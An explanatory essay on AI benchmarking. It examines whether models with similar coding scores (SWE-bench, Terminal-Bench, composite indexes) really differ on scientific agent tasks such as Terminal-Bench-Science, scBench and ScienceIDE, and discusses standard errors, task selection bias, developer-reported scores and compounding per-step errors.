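# Why language models with similar coding scores differ on scientific research tasks

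## Coding benchmarks, scientific agent tasks and scaffolds

A language model is a program that continues a given text. Developers train it on very large collections of text and code, then on tasks such as answering questions and writing programs. Developers and researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Most announcements of new models include scores on coding benchmarks, but models with similar coding scores can score far apart on scientific tasks. Some researchers infer from such cases that coding scores are a poor guide to research ability. Whether this inference holds depends on what the two kinds of benchmark measure and on the software that connects a model to its task.

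### One turn of the agent loop

A language model only produces text, so it cannot open a file or run a command by itself. It becomes an agent when another program carries out the actions specified in its text.

Suppose a model has to find out why a piece of software crashes. The surrounding program first assembles the context, which is everything the model will receive on this turn: standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the task, and a record of what has happened so far. The program sends this to the model, which replies in a prescribed format with the name of a tool and its arguments. For example, it might name the shell, which runs typed commands, and give a command that lists the files in a folder. The program runs the command, appends the output to the context and sends the longer context back, which completes one turn. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) and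 *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) describe this cycle in nearly the same terms. It repeats until the model submits a final answer or the program reaches its turn limit.

An agent is a language model run in a loop in which it chooses actions, uses tools, receives the results and continues until it submits an answer. The scaffold is everything around the model: the prompts, the tools, the control logic and the environment in which commands run. Many people call it a harness, and *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) treats the two words as synonyms, though usage in the field is still unsettled. Scaffolds differ a good deal. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) compares the source code of 13 open-source coding scaffolds and contrasts a simple loop that retries until tests pass with a design that searches through a tree of candidate fixes.

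Claude Code (from Anthropic), Codex (from OpenAI) and the much smaller mini-SWE-agent are general coding scaffolds. A domain-tailored scaffold has tools, instructions or checks made for one scientific field. An agent benchmark always scores a model and scaffold together, even when the headline mentions only the model.

An agent's trajectory is the full record of its messages, actions and tool outputs during one attempt. Anthropic calls this a transcript and distinguishes it from the outcome. In its example, a flight-booking agent may end by saying that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Most benchmarks grade the outcome, and researchers read trajectories afterwards to find out what went wrong.

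### How tests produce a coding score

The usual format for a coding task comes from *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which is built from material on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. Users report bugs or request features there in written issues. Programmers submit code to resolve them as pull requests, which a project's maintainers may merge. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that had been merged, resolved an issue, changed the project's tests, and made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

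For each task, the agent receives the text of the issue and the repository as it was before the fix. It must return a patch, a file that lists the lines to remove and add. A grading program applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. The first group fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The second group already passes on the old code and is run again to check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The agent never sees the tests that came with the original fix. A task counts as solved only if every test passes, with no partial credit. The pass rate is the share of tasks, or of attempts at them, that are solved.

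Much of the difficulty is finding the right place to edit. The average SWE-bench issue has 195 words and the average codebase has 438,000 lines in about 3,000 files, while the programmers' fixes changed 33 lines on average. In 2023, the best model that Jimenez and colleagues tested, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues. A search algorithm picked the files and the model wrote a patch from them, without an agent loop.

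### What replaced SWE-bench Verified

In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the SWE-bench problems and kept 500 that seemed sound. This subset, SWE-bench Verified, became the standard coding benchmark in model announcements. OpenAI has since dropped it, and gave two reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026).

Engineers audited 138 problems that an OpenAI model had not solved consistently over 64 runs, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In one problem from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`. That name doesn't appear in the issue, so an agent that fixes the problem correctly but names the function something else fails.

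Memorization can also raise coding scores. SWE-bench tasks come from public code, which developers use to train models. When prompted, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced details of some original fixes or problem texts. OpenAI concluded that further gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure to it during training.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a harder successor. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited the benchmark, estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and retracted its recommendation.

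No single coding benchmark has become standard. *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (Berndt, Ralph and colleagues, 2026) identifies nine in the reports that accompanied GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. SWE-bench Verified is not among them, and SWE-bench Pro appears only in the Claude report. Only DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench appear in all three. DeepSWE has 113 tasks that people wrote from scratch, so there is no historical fix that a model could have memorised. Terminal-Bench consists of command-line tasks, each with its own environment, a human-written solution and tests that check the result. FrontierCode, which appears in two of the reports, uses tasks from the maintainers of real projects, and its grading is meant to establish whether a maintainer would merge the change.

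These benchmarks also change faster than their predecessors. Terminal-Bench's maintainers removed eight tasks for version 4.0, two of them because every current model solved them in all five attempts, and repaired 19 others. They also gave every task an eight-hour limit.

Because no one test is enough, many comparisons rest on composites. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis publishes one, the Coding Agent Index, and Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* sets out the components of version 2.1, current since November 2026:

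| Component | Tasks | What the agent does | Score for one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode-AA 2.0 | 132 | Changes a real open-source repository | 0 if any blocking check fails, otherwise 70–100% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 66 | Completes a job at the command line | Pass or fail on a test suite |
| SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA | 124 | Answers a question about how a repository's code works | Pass only if the answer meets every criterion |

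Each agent makes three attempts per task. The firm averages the attempts within a task, then the tasks within a benchmark, then the three benchmarks with equal weight, so a Terminal-Bench task is worth about half a point of the index and a FrontierCode task only about a quarter of a point. An attempt scores zero if the agent cheats, for instance by copying a published solution, or if the model ends it by refusing on safety grounds.

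Scores from different versions of the index are not comparable, because it has gone through seven revisions since May 2026 and the repository questions are the only original component that still has the same tasks. Equal totals can also come from different component scores. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* warns that an agent can be strong at explaining a repository and weaker at patching it, or the reverse. The coding score also includes a little science, because Terminal-Bench covers scientific computing, with tasks such as `gsea-proteomics` and `glycan-ms2-elucidation`.

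### A bug fix beside a cell count

A scientific agent task is a multi-step task taken from research practice, in which the agent works with data or simulations and must return a checkable result. Terminal-Bench-Science contains 70 such tasks, ranging from astronomy to theorem proving, which its organisers selected from 920 proposals by researchers. *SpatialBench* (Workman, Yang and colleagues, 2025) contains 146 smaller tasks, which are easier to compare with a bug fix. They come from spatial transcriptomics, a family of methods that measure which genes are active in a slice of tissue and where. Each task provides a real analysis stopped just before one step, and the agent must complete that step. Workman, Yang and colleagues work at LatchBio, a company that sells an agent for this kind of analysis.

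One of the published examples uses data from kidney tissue. Some cells in such a dataset yielded too few molecules to be useful, so an analyst removes them first. The agent's instructions are to filter out cells with "very low total UMI counts" (roughly, the number of RNA molecules the instrument detected in a cell) and return how many remain.

For comparison, one task in SWE-bench Verified is to fix a bug in Django, a Python toolkit for building websites. Django's username check accepts a name that ends in a line break. The official fix replaces one symbol in a text pattern, in two places. Current benchmarks contain much harder problems, but this one has the usual form.

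The Django issue nearly states the goal, which is that names ending in a line break should fail the check. The kidney prompt contains no number, and what counts as "very low" depends on the instrument. Spatial methods usually detect fewer molecules per cell than methods that take the tissue apart first, so an analyst who borrows a cutoff from the latter will throw away good cells. This difference between coding and scientific tasks is one of degree, since the pylint tests depended on a name that no one had given the agent, while another SpatialBench task spells out every step of a calculation and is close to a plain programming exercise.

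The tasks differ more sharply in the feedback the agent gets while working. The Django agent can try a name with a line break, see that the check accepts it, make the edit and see that the check now rejects it. It can also run the project's existing tests. In the kidney task, cutoffs of 10 and 100 molecules both run without an error and return a believable number. The data contain evidence for choosing between them, such as how the counts are distributed, but the agent has to think to look for it and know how to interpret it.

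Both agents choose their own method. The Django agent's choice hardly matters, because any edit that produces the right behaviour should pass, but the kidney agent's choice of cutoff largely determines its answer.

The grading also differs, although both graders are automatic and give a pass or a fail. The Django grader runs the repaired code. The SpatialBench grader compares the agent's number with one from an expert's analysis, regardless of how the agent arrived at it. In a sample configuration for a filtering task of this kind, the expected count is 1,374,915 cells, give or take 50. Workman and colleagues chose that margin to forgive trivial differences, such as "fewer than 10" against "10 or fewer", and to fail an agent that discards 40% of the cells. An agent may also fail for using a cutoff that another competent analyst would defend.

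Both scientific and coding benchmarks contain faulty tasks. LatchBio's *Human Verification of SpatialBench* reports how human experts did on a later version of the benchmark, with 159 tasks, using only the prompts and data. After two rounds, at least one expert had reproduced the expected answer on 115 tasks. On one of the other 44, the reviewer reached the intended biological conclusion but not the expected correlations, partly because the prompt didn't specify how close two cells must be to count as neighbours. Not all 44 are faulty, since some experts rushed, and in the second round new experts failed two of ten control tasks that others had already solved. Still, the 44 make up 28% of the tasks, close to the 30% that OpenAI found broken in SWE-bench Pro.

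### The argument from equal coding scores

In the post that announced the benchmark, LatchBio's *SpatialBench*, the company described its purpose as showing that "what worked for coding will not necessarily work for biology". LatchBio has a commercial interest in that being true, which is a reason to check the argument rather than to dismiss it. In its general form it runs:

1. Two models have equal coding scores.
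2. They differ on scientific agent tasks.
3. Neither chance nor the scaffold explains the difference.
4. So scientific tasks need something that coding scores do not capture.

Coding scores are therefore a poor proxy for a model's ability to do research as an agent.

In the first premise, "equal" coding scores can only mean scores too close to tell apart. Two models with such scores form a matched pair when someone compares their scores on scientific tasks. They may still differ in coding skill, for example if one has memorised old fixes or loses points because it refuses security tasks. A gap on scientific tasks might then be an ordinary difference in coding skill that the coding benchmark missed.

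The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which works by elimination but considers only two alternative explanations. The kidney task suggests another. When a prompt leaves a choice open and the grader accepts only one answer, a model can score higher simply because its default settings match the task writer's.

Even if all three premises hold, the fourth line establishes only that coding scores leave something out. The missing factor could be knowledge of a field, judgement about data, or the ability to avoid small mistakes over a long job, and each would call for a different remedy. It doesn't follow that coding scores are a "poor proxy". Two people of the same height can differ in weight by thirty kilograms, yet height is still a fair predictor of weight across a population. Similarly, a pair of models with matching coding scores can't show how much those scores leave out. That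 is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure, and answering it requires results from many models across the whole range of scores.

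## How large the gaps are and which ones are certain

Leaderboard scores alone are not enough to confirm the argument's first two premises, that the models have equal coding scores and unequal scientific ones. A small gap between two scores may be due to chance, and a coding test that is easy for both models may not reveal a real difference between them.

### Two benchmarks from the same team

Terminal-Bench-Science comes from the same team as the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench and uses the same format, so comparing the two is a good first test. Version 0.1 came out in August 2026, with 70 tasks in the life sciences (19), the physical sciences (17), mathematics (17), engineering (9) and the Earth sciences (8). In one task, the agent uses satellite images to classify 40 lakes on the Greenland ice sheet by how they drained. In another, it proves an inequality in Lean, a language for proofs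 that a computer can check.

At the first release, nine models each attempted every task three times, for a total of 210 attempts per model, in general coding scaffolds. The table shows their pass rates alongside those on Terminal-Bench 3.0, a set of 74 tasks, where the same model has a score. The first three coding scores come from *Terminal-Bench-Science*, a page by Snorkel AI, one of the benchmark's sponsors, that also lists results for related tests. The other three come from Terminal-Bench's own release.

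| Model | Scaffold | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 30.0% | 42.7% | 12.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 22.4% | 34.6% | 12.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code | 21.4% | 34.1% | 12.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 10.5% | 21.1% | 10.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Codex | 8.6% | 20.8% | 12.2 |
| GLM 5.3 | Claude Code | 8.1% | – | – |
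| Kimi K3 | Claude Code | 7.1% | – | – |
| Grok 4.6 | Grok Build | 7.1% | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Codex | 3.3% | 14.3% | 11.0 |

The six models with both scores rank in the same order on both benchmarks, and each scores 11 to 13 points lower on science. Subtracting 12 points from each coding score gives every science score to within 1.5 points. Opus 5 leads Sol by 7.6 points on science and 8.1 points on coding, so this pair gives no evidence of an ability that the coding benchmark doesn't measure.

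These six models show no gap between coding and science on the two benchmarks, where a gap should be easiest to see because so little else differs between the tests. But the sample is small, with models from only two companies, and the benchmarks overlap in content, since Terminal-Bench 3.0 includes some scientific analyses and formal proofs.

### Whether a lead of 7.6 points could be luck

If the team had collected a different 70 tasks of the same kind, every score would have been a little higher or lower. The standard error is the typical size of that change. For a pass rate $p$ measured on $n$ independent trials, it is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Two equally able systems will differ by more than one standard error of the difference about a third of the time, and by more than two about one time in twenty.

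How certain the 7.6-point lead is depends on what counts as a trial. If all 210 attempts are independent, the standard error is 3.2 points for Opus 5 and 2.9 for Sol. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, 4.3 points, so the lead is about 1.8 standard errors. The margins on Snorkel AI's leaderboard match those calculated by treating every attempt as independent.

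But three attempts at one task are not independent, since an agent that doesn't know how to calibrate a certain sensor will probably fail all three times. In the extreme case, where all three attempts always end the same way, there are effectively only 70 trials. The standard errors then rise to 5.5 and 5.0 points, the standard error of the difference rises to 7.4, and the lead shrinks to about 1.0 standard error.

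The truth lies between the two, and one formula covers the whole range:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{210}\,(1+2\rho)}$$

$\rho$ is the correlation between attempts at the same task. The count is 210 if $\rho$ is 0 and 70 if it is 1. Workman, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide data for estimating $\rho$ in *scBench*, a benchmark of 394 biology tasks. They also ran every task three times, averaged the attempts within each task, and published intervals that imply a standard error of 2.3 points for Claude Opus 4.5. The standard error would have been about 1.5 points if every attempt counted as a separate observation and about 2.5 if only every task did, so $\rho$ was roughly 0.8. If the correlation is the same on Terminal-Bench-Science, Opus 5's lead over Sol is 1.1 standard errors.

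Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* gives a somewhat smaller standard error for Terminal-Bench-Science, 3.5 to 4.5 points per model, which would make the lead 1.2 to 1.5 standard errors. The lead doesn't reach two standard errors under any of these estimates. If each task counts as one unit, the benchmark would need about 265 tasks for a lead of this size to reach two.

Opus 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is much more certain. It is 19.5 points, or about 3.0 standard errors even with only 70 trials. But Opus 4.8 scores half as high as Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench 3.0, so the two models don't have similar coding scores.

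The smaller margins are right for comparing two systems on these particular 70 tasks, because the choice of tasks then adds no error and only the variation between runs matters. The argument about coding scores concerns scientific work in general, so its margins must also include the error from the choice of tasks.

Comparing the systems task by task could settle more than comparing their totals. Both systems face the same tasks, so a hard batch lowers both scores, and that effect cancels out of the difference. Suppose, for simplicity, that Opus 5 solves 21 of the 70 tasks and Sol solves 16. If Sol's 16 are all among the 21, Opus 5 solves five tasks that Sol doesn't, and Sol solves none that Opus 5 doesn't. Two equal systems would split five tasks that unevenly only about 6% of the time. If the systems have only five solved tasks in common, Opus 5 alone solves 16 tasks and Sol alone solves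 11. Equal systems would produce a split at least that uneven more than 40% of the time. Both cases give the same totals, so a leaderboard doesn't show which one occurred.

### When the coding test is too easy

When most models can nearly complete a coding benchmark, few tasks remain on which they can differ. On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, Claude Fable 5 scored 83.8% and Opus 4.8 scored 78.9%, a difference of about four tasks. On version 3.0, the gap between the two was 12.7 points, or about nine of 74 tasks, according to Terminal-Bench's release.

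Their gap on Terminal-Bench-Science is 10.9 points, and the harder coding test shows a gap of the same size. An analyst with only the older coding scores might have called the models nearly equal at coding and attributed the science gap to a separate research ability.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a more extreme case. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, which is no longer run on new models, has Astra at 87.27% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 85.77%, both in the Terminus 2 scaffold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists them at 67.0 and 65.1 on version 1.4 of the Coding Agent Index, which took a third of its score from that same benchmark. On the current Terminal-Bench-Science leaderboard, Astra is at 68.1% and Sol at 22.4%. But the two models are not equal at coding, so they aren't a matched pair. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 harder tasks, Astra scores 57.9% and Sol 37.3%, a gap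 of 2.4 standard errors with tasks as the units.

Easy tasks that both models solve also narrow the gap between their scores. Suppose two models take a test of 100 tasks. Both solve the same 50 easy ones, and they solve 25 and 20 of the rest, so they score 75% and 70%. Without the easy tasks, they would score 50% and 40%, which doubles the gap to ten points. A five-point gap on one benchmark and a ten-point gap on another may therefore reflect the same difference in ability if the first benchmark has a larger share of easy tasks.

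### The matched pairs

Coding scores are comparable only if the models were tested in similar ways. R&D World, a trade publication, reports that Opus 4.8's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 74.6 to 82.7 when Anthropic switched the agent harness from Terminus 2 to mini-SWE-agent. The Terminal-Bench team reports 78.9 with Claude Code. These three scores for the same model differ by more than Opus 5 and Sol do on science.

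In the table below, the two coding scores in each comparison come from the same source. The scores for the oldest pair come from *Coding on Terminal-Bench 2.0* on Wizwand, a site that collects scores from elsewhere, and both models ran in Terminus. The Terminal-Bench 3.0 scores and the coding scores of Claude Opus 5.5 come from Snorkel AI, and the rest come from OpenAI's launch table for Astra. The science scores come from the public leaderboard or scBench. The fourth column gives the science gap in standard errors, treating each task as one observation.

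| Pair | Coding scores | Science scores | Gap | Equal at coding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | Terminal-Bench 2.0: 59.3 and 54.0 | scBench: 49.9 and 45.2 | 1.5 | Close, but Opus 4.5 is ahead |
| Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Index 1.4: 68.1 and 65.1; Terminal-Bench 4.0: 52.6 and 37.3 | Terminal-Bench-Science: 30.0 and 22.4 | 1.0 | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 | Index 1.4: 65.1 and 67.2; Terminal-Bench 3.0: 34.6 and 34.1 | Terminal-Bench-Science: 22.4 and 21.4 | 0.1 | Yes |
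| GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 | Index 1.4: 67.0 and 68.1; Terminal-Bench 4.0: 57.9 and 52.6 | Terminal-Bench-Science: 68.1 and 30.0 | 4.9 | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 | Terminal-Bench 4.0: 57.9 and 55.8 | Terminal-Bench-Science: 68.1 and 40.0 | 3.5 | Close, but Astra is ahead |
| GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | Terminal-Bench 4.0: 58.2 and 64.8 | Terminal-Bench-Science: 68.1 and 63.3 | 0.6 | Close, but Opus 5.5 is ahead |

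Opus 5 and Sol do not have similar coding scores, even though no single coding gap between them reaches two standard errors. Opus 5 leads on every coding benchmark for which OpenAI gives both scores, and that consistency is better evidence of a difference than any one gap. Its lead is 1.0 point on DeepSWE, 5.9 on the main set of FrontierCode and 15.3 on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 are closer to a true matched pair, but they don't support the argument much. Opus 4.5 leads by 4.7 points on science and by about the same amount on coding. Most of the science gap also comes from one of the six platforms in scBench, which are commercial systems that laboratories use to take measurements from single cells. That platform, MissionBio, reads DNA and proteins rather than RNA, and Workman and colleagues included it to test whether agents could handle something outside the benchmark's main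 subject. Opus 4.5 leads there by 14.9 points, the largest difference on any platform. When platforms are weighted by their number of tasks, MissionBio accounts for about two thirds of the overall gap. On the other five platforms together, Opus 4.5 leads by about two points, and GPT-5.2 is ahead on one of them, Illumina.

Astra and Opus 5 score within about a point of each other on the Coding Agent Index, DeepSWE and both versions of FrontierCode, and neither leads consistently. Astra leads by 5.3 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, but that is only 0.6 standard errors. On Terminal-Bench-Science, they are 38.1 points apart. OpenAI reports 64.6% for Astra, slightly below the leaderboard's figure. Even with that lower score, the gap is 4.4 standard errors, which is too large to be plausibly explained by chance in the choice of tasks.

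The leaderboard now has 17 systems, which can form 136 pairs, so anyone who searches the pairs with similar coding scores for the largest science gap will find a large one partly by luck. A gap of 4.9 standard errors is still convincing after allowing for this selection, but a gap of two would not be. Choosing the largest gap also leaves out pairs with similar scores in both coding and science. Sol and Fable 5 are nearly equal on both, and Astra and Opus 5.5 are close.

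In late November 2026, Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* listed Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 65.8% each on Terminal-Bench 4.1, the newest tie on a coding benchmark. It gave a science score only for Opus 5.5, so the tie doesn't yet show whether models with equal coding scores differ on science.

### Tasks that reviewers kept because models failed them

The gap between Astra and Opus 5 may also come from how the benchmark selects tasks, which a standard error doesn't measure. Terminal-Bench-Science accepts a task only if current frontier systems don't solve it easily. For version 0.1, the team calibrated difficulty against Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, before Astra was publicly available.

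Filtering out the tasks that one model solves can create a gap between models with equal scores. Suppose two models each solve 60 of 100 tasks, 40 of them in common. If a reviewer removes every task the first model solves, 40 tasks remain. The first model now scores 0%, and the second scores 50% because it solves 20 of the remaining tasks.

The real filter was much milder, since Opus 5 still solves 30% of the tasks that passed it. It also worked against Sol, so it doesn't necessarily favour either model when Opus 5 is compared with Sol. But it does favour a later model over Opus 5. Opus 5.5 also fits this pattern, leading Opus 5 by 12.2 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, according to the two sources in the table, and by 33.3 points on science.

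Selection is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Fable 5.1 also came out after the benchmark and reached only 40.0% on the public leaderboard. The later models may be much better at this work. Measuring the filter's effect would require running Astra and Opus 5 on the tasks that reviewers rejected as too easy, or on a new set that wasn't screened with either model.

Dropping tasks that every model solves is less harmful, because it widens existing gaps, as in the example with 50 easy tasks, but can't reverse the order of the models or create a gap between models that were tied. The greater risk is in screening tasks with some models and then comparing those models with others. The same question will come up with each new release of Terminal-Bench-Science, because the team plans to recalibrate every version against the strongest models of the day. It also applies to BioBench-Hard, which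 LatchBio released on 1 December 2026 with 80 of the hardest tasks from its benchmark suite.

### A second scientific benchmark for the same pair

If Astra had a large general advantage over Opus 5 in science, it should show up on other scientific tests. *ScienceIDE* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested both models on ScienceIDE-Hard, a set of 85 tasks from five large simulation programs used in astrophysics, plasma physics and ocean and atmospheric science. The agent repairs faulty code in 52 tasks and rebuilds a missing part in the other 33. It must then run the program and produce results that agree with hidden reference values. Each of the fifteen models tested had one hour per task and ran in Codex, Claude Code or Gemini CLI.

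Fable 5.1 solved 67.1% of tasks, Opus 5 64.6%, Astra 63.1% and Sol 55.0%. The other eleven models all scored below 40%. Astra leads Opus 5 by 38 points on Terminal-Bench-Science but trails it by 1.5 points here. Geng and colleagues warn against reading the top scores as a ranking, partly because Fable 5.1 has only one scored attempt per task. Even its 12-point lead over Sol is only 1.6 standard errors when the standard error is calculated across tasks.

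Extra attempts at each task wouldn't narrow that uncertainty much. Astra's first three attempts gave mixed results on only eight of the 85 tasks. If each attempt had succeeded independently with a probability equal to Astra's overall success rate, about 59 tasks would have had mixed results. Most of the uncertainty in Astra's score therefore comes from which tasks are in the set.

Astra is far ahead of Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench-Science, whose tasks reviewers had screened with Opus 5, but level with it on ScienceIDE-Hard. The tie limits how far Astra's lead can be generalized to other scientific tasks, but it doesn't invalidate the Terminal-Bench-Science result. ScienceIDE-Hard's tasks are closer to ordinary software repair, so models that code equally well might be expected to do equally well on them. The tasks were also screened for difficulty with a reference solver.

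The models' ranking also depends on the time limit. After ten minutes, Astra had solved 49.6% of the tasks and Fable 5.1 had solved 25.9%. Fable 5.1 caught up at about 31 minutes and finished ahead. Between 20 minutes and the end of the hour, Astra gained 2.0 points and Opus 5 gained 16.0. These figures come from hour-long runs, and agents that knew they had only ten minutes might have worked differently.

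### Different leaders in different fields

The order of the models also changes within a single benchmark. These are the pass rates by field on Terminal-Bench-Science, from Snorkel AI's leaderboard:

| Field | Tasks | Opus 5 | Sol | Fable 5 | Astra | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life sciences | 19 | 29.8% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 59.6% | 54.4% |
| Physical sciences | 17 | 27.5% | 23.5% | 17.6% | 58.8% | 60.8% |
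| Mathematics | 17 | 25.5% | 31.4% | 33.3% | 80.4% | 76.5% |
| Engineering | 9 | 29.6% | 14.8% | 11.1% | 70.4% | 63.0% |
| Earth sciences | 8 | 45.8% | 20.8% | 25.0% | 79.2% | 62.5% |

Opus 5 leads Sol and Fable 5 in four fields and trails both in mathematics. Its overall lead over Sol is 16 successful attempts out of 210. When the percentages are converted back into attempts, Opus 5 leads Sol by seven in the life sciences, six in the Earth sciences, four in engineering and two in the physical sciences, and trails by three in mathematics. The eight Earth science tasks account for more than a third of the net lead. The two models might have tied if the team had accepted a few more theorems and slightly fewer climate and geology tasks.

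Astra leads Opus 5.5 in every field except the physical sciences, where Opus 5.5 is ahead by one attempt out of 51. Lower-ranked models have more uneven results across fields. Grok 4.7 succeeds on about a quarter of the attempts in engineering and in the Earth sciences, but on 3.9% in mathematics. Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeds on 23.5% in the physical sciences and none in mathematics. An overall science score averages these results, so it depends on how many tasks the benchmark has in each field.

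The gaps between models vary more when the tasks are divided into smaller groups. On the 31 ScienceIDE-Hard tasks from PLUTO, a program for simulating astrophysical gas flows, Astra and Sol both succeed about 47.3% of the time. On the nine tasks from Athena++, a program with a similar purpose, Astra succeeds 96.3% of the time and Sol 38.5%. The two groups also differ in the kind of task and the programming language, so Astra's lead on Athena++ doesn't necessarily come from better knowledge of the field.

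scBench has more tasks per division than either of these benchmarks, and it ran all eight of its models in one scaffold, mini-SWE-agent. The overall scores run from 29.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 52.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, a range of 23.6 points. Averaged over the models, scores vary even more between platforms, from 26.4% on MissionBio to 59.1% on CSGenetics. Grok-4 is seventh of the eight models overall but scores slightly higher than third-placed GPT-5.2 on MissionBio, 24.7% against 23.0%. That particular reversal is well within the margin of error. The top of the table is more stable across task types, with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6 scoring highest in each of the six categories for which Workman and colleagues report results by model.

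These results don't show that any one model is better at scientific research overall. Astra leads on Terminal-Bench-Science and Fable 5.1 leads on ScienceIDE-Hard, though the order at the top is uncertain. Many separate strengths would explain the evidence at least as well as one general research ability that coding tests don't measure.

### Scores that developers report for their own models

Model developers are the first to report many coding and science scores, and the details of their testing can change a score by more than the gaps between models. Anthropic reports 52.6% for Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench-Science, while the public leaderboard lists 40.0%. Anthropic's setup doesn't seem to raise scores in general, because its results for Opus 5 (29.0%) and Fable 5 (24.7%) are both close to the leaderboard's. Variation between runs probably doesn't explain the difference either. If Anthropic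 made three attempts per task, as the leaderboard did, the 12.6-point difference is at least 2.6 times the standard error expected from repeating the same tasks.

Safeguards are one possible cause. When Fable 5.1's safety systems block a request, another model may take over. In Anthropic's tests on this benchmark, Opus 4.8 completed the blocked cybersecurity tasks and Opus 5 completed the blocked biology tasks. Fable 5.1's score therefore partly reflects other models' work, and a tester who handles blocked requests differently will get a different score.

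Safeguards can also lower coding scores. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5.1 scores 55.8%, while Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, scores 60.9%. R&D World reports safety refusals in 20.9% of the earlier Fable 5's trials on Terminal-Bench 2.1. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. When another model finishes an attempt, Artificial Analysis scores it like any other on its index and reports how often this happens.

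A developer can also choose favourable settings. OpenAI's launch table for Astra gives each model's highest score at any effort setting, and picking the best of several runs raises a score slightly even when the settings make no real difference. On FrontierCode, OpenAI gave Astra an extra message about writing clean, mergeable code, adapted from the one Astra receives in Codex. OpenAI says it didn't optimise this message for the benchmark. Astra's scores there are within a point of Opus 5's, so even a modest effect from the message would decide which model is ahead.

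A developer that builds its own benchmark chooses which abilities to test and can adjust the tasks while watching its own models attempt them. MedChemBench is an internal OpenAI benchmark for medicinal chemistry, and OpenAI's table lists scores on it for Astra and Sol but not for any Claude model. The same is true of GeneBench Pro. These results can show progress from one OpenAI model to the next, but they can't provide a matched pair of models from different companies.

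Astra and Fable 5.1 show a clear gap on science in the public leaderboard's figures, but not in the companies' own. The gap is 28.1 points (3.5 standard errors) on the public leaderboard and 12.0 points (1.5 standard errors) in the figures from OpenAI and Anthropic.

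## How small differences per step grow over a long task

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 score about the same on coding benchmarks but 38 points apart on Terminal-Bench-Science. A small difference in ability at each decision could produce a gap this large, because research tasks often involve many decisions, each of which depends on earlier ones.

### Thirty decisions in a row

Suppose a task needs $k$ decisions, a single wrong one ruins the result, and an agent gets each one right with probability $p$, whatever happened earlier. The agent then completes the task with probability $p^k$. The table applies this formula to two hypothetical agents, one with $p = 0.99$ and the other with $p = 0.97$.

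| Decisions in the task | Success at 99% per decision | Success at 97% per decision | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 86% | 9 |
| 30 | 74% | 40% | 34 |
| 54 | 58% | 19% | 39 |
| 100 | 37% | 5% | 32 |
| 200 | 13% | 0.2% | 13 |

The two agents have fairly similar success rates on tasks with five decisions, but they are 34 percentage points apart on tasks with thirty. The gap peaks near 54 decisions and then shrinks, because both agents nearly always fail on very long tasks.

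*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to find how long a task can get before success falls below a chosen rate $s$. This length is $\ln s / \ln p$. For a success rate of 50%, it is 69 decisions for the first agent and 23 for the second.

One experiment measured how far real models get when every step is trivial. Each model received a dictionary that paired words with whole numbers and had to add up the numbers for a list of words. GPT-5 could process 2,176 words in one reply and get the right total at least 80% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432. If every step carried the same risk of error, these results would correspond to about one error in 10,000 steps for GPT-5 and one in 2,000 for Claude Sonnet 4. At those rates, both models would score above 99% on a list of ten words.

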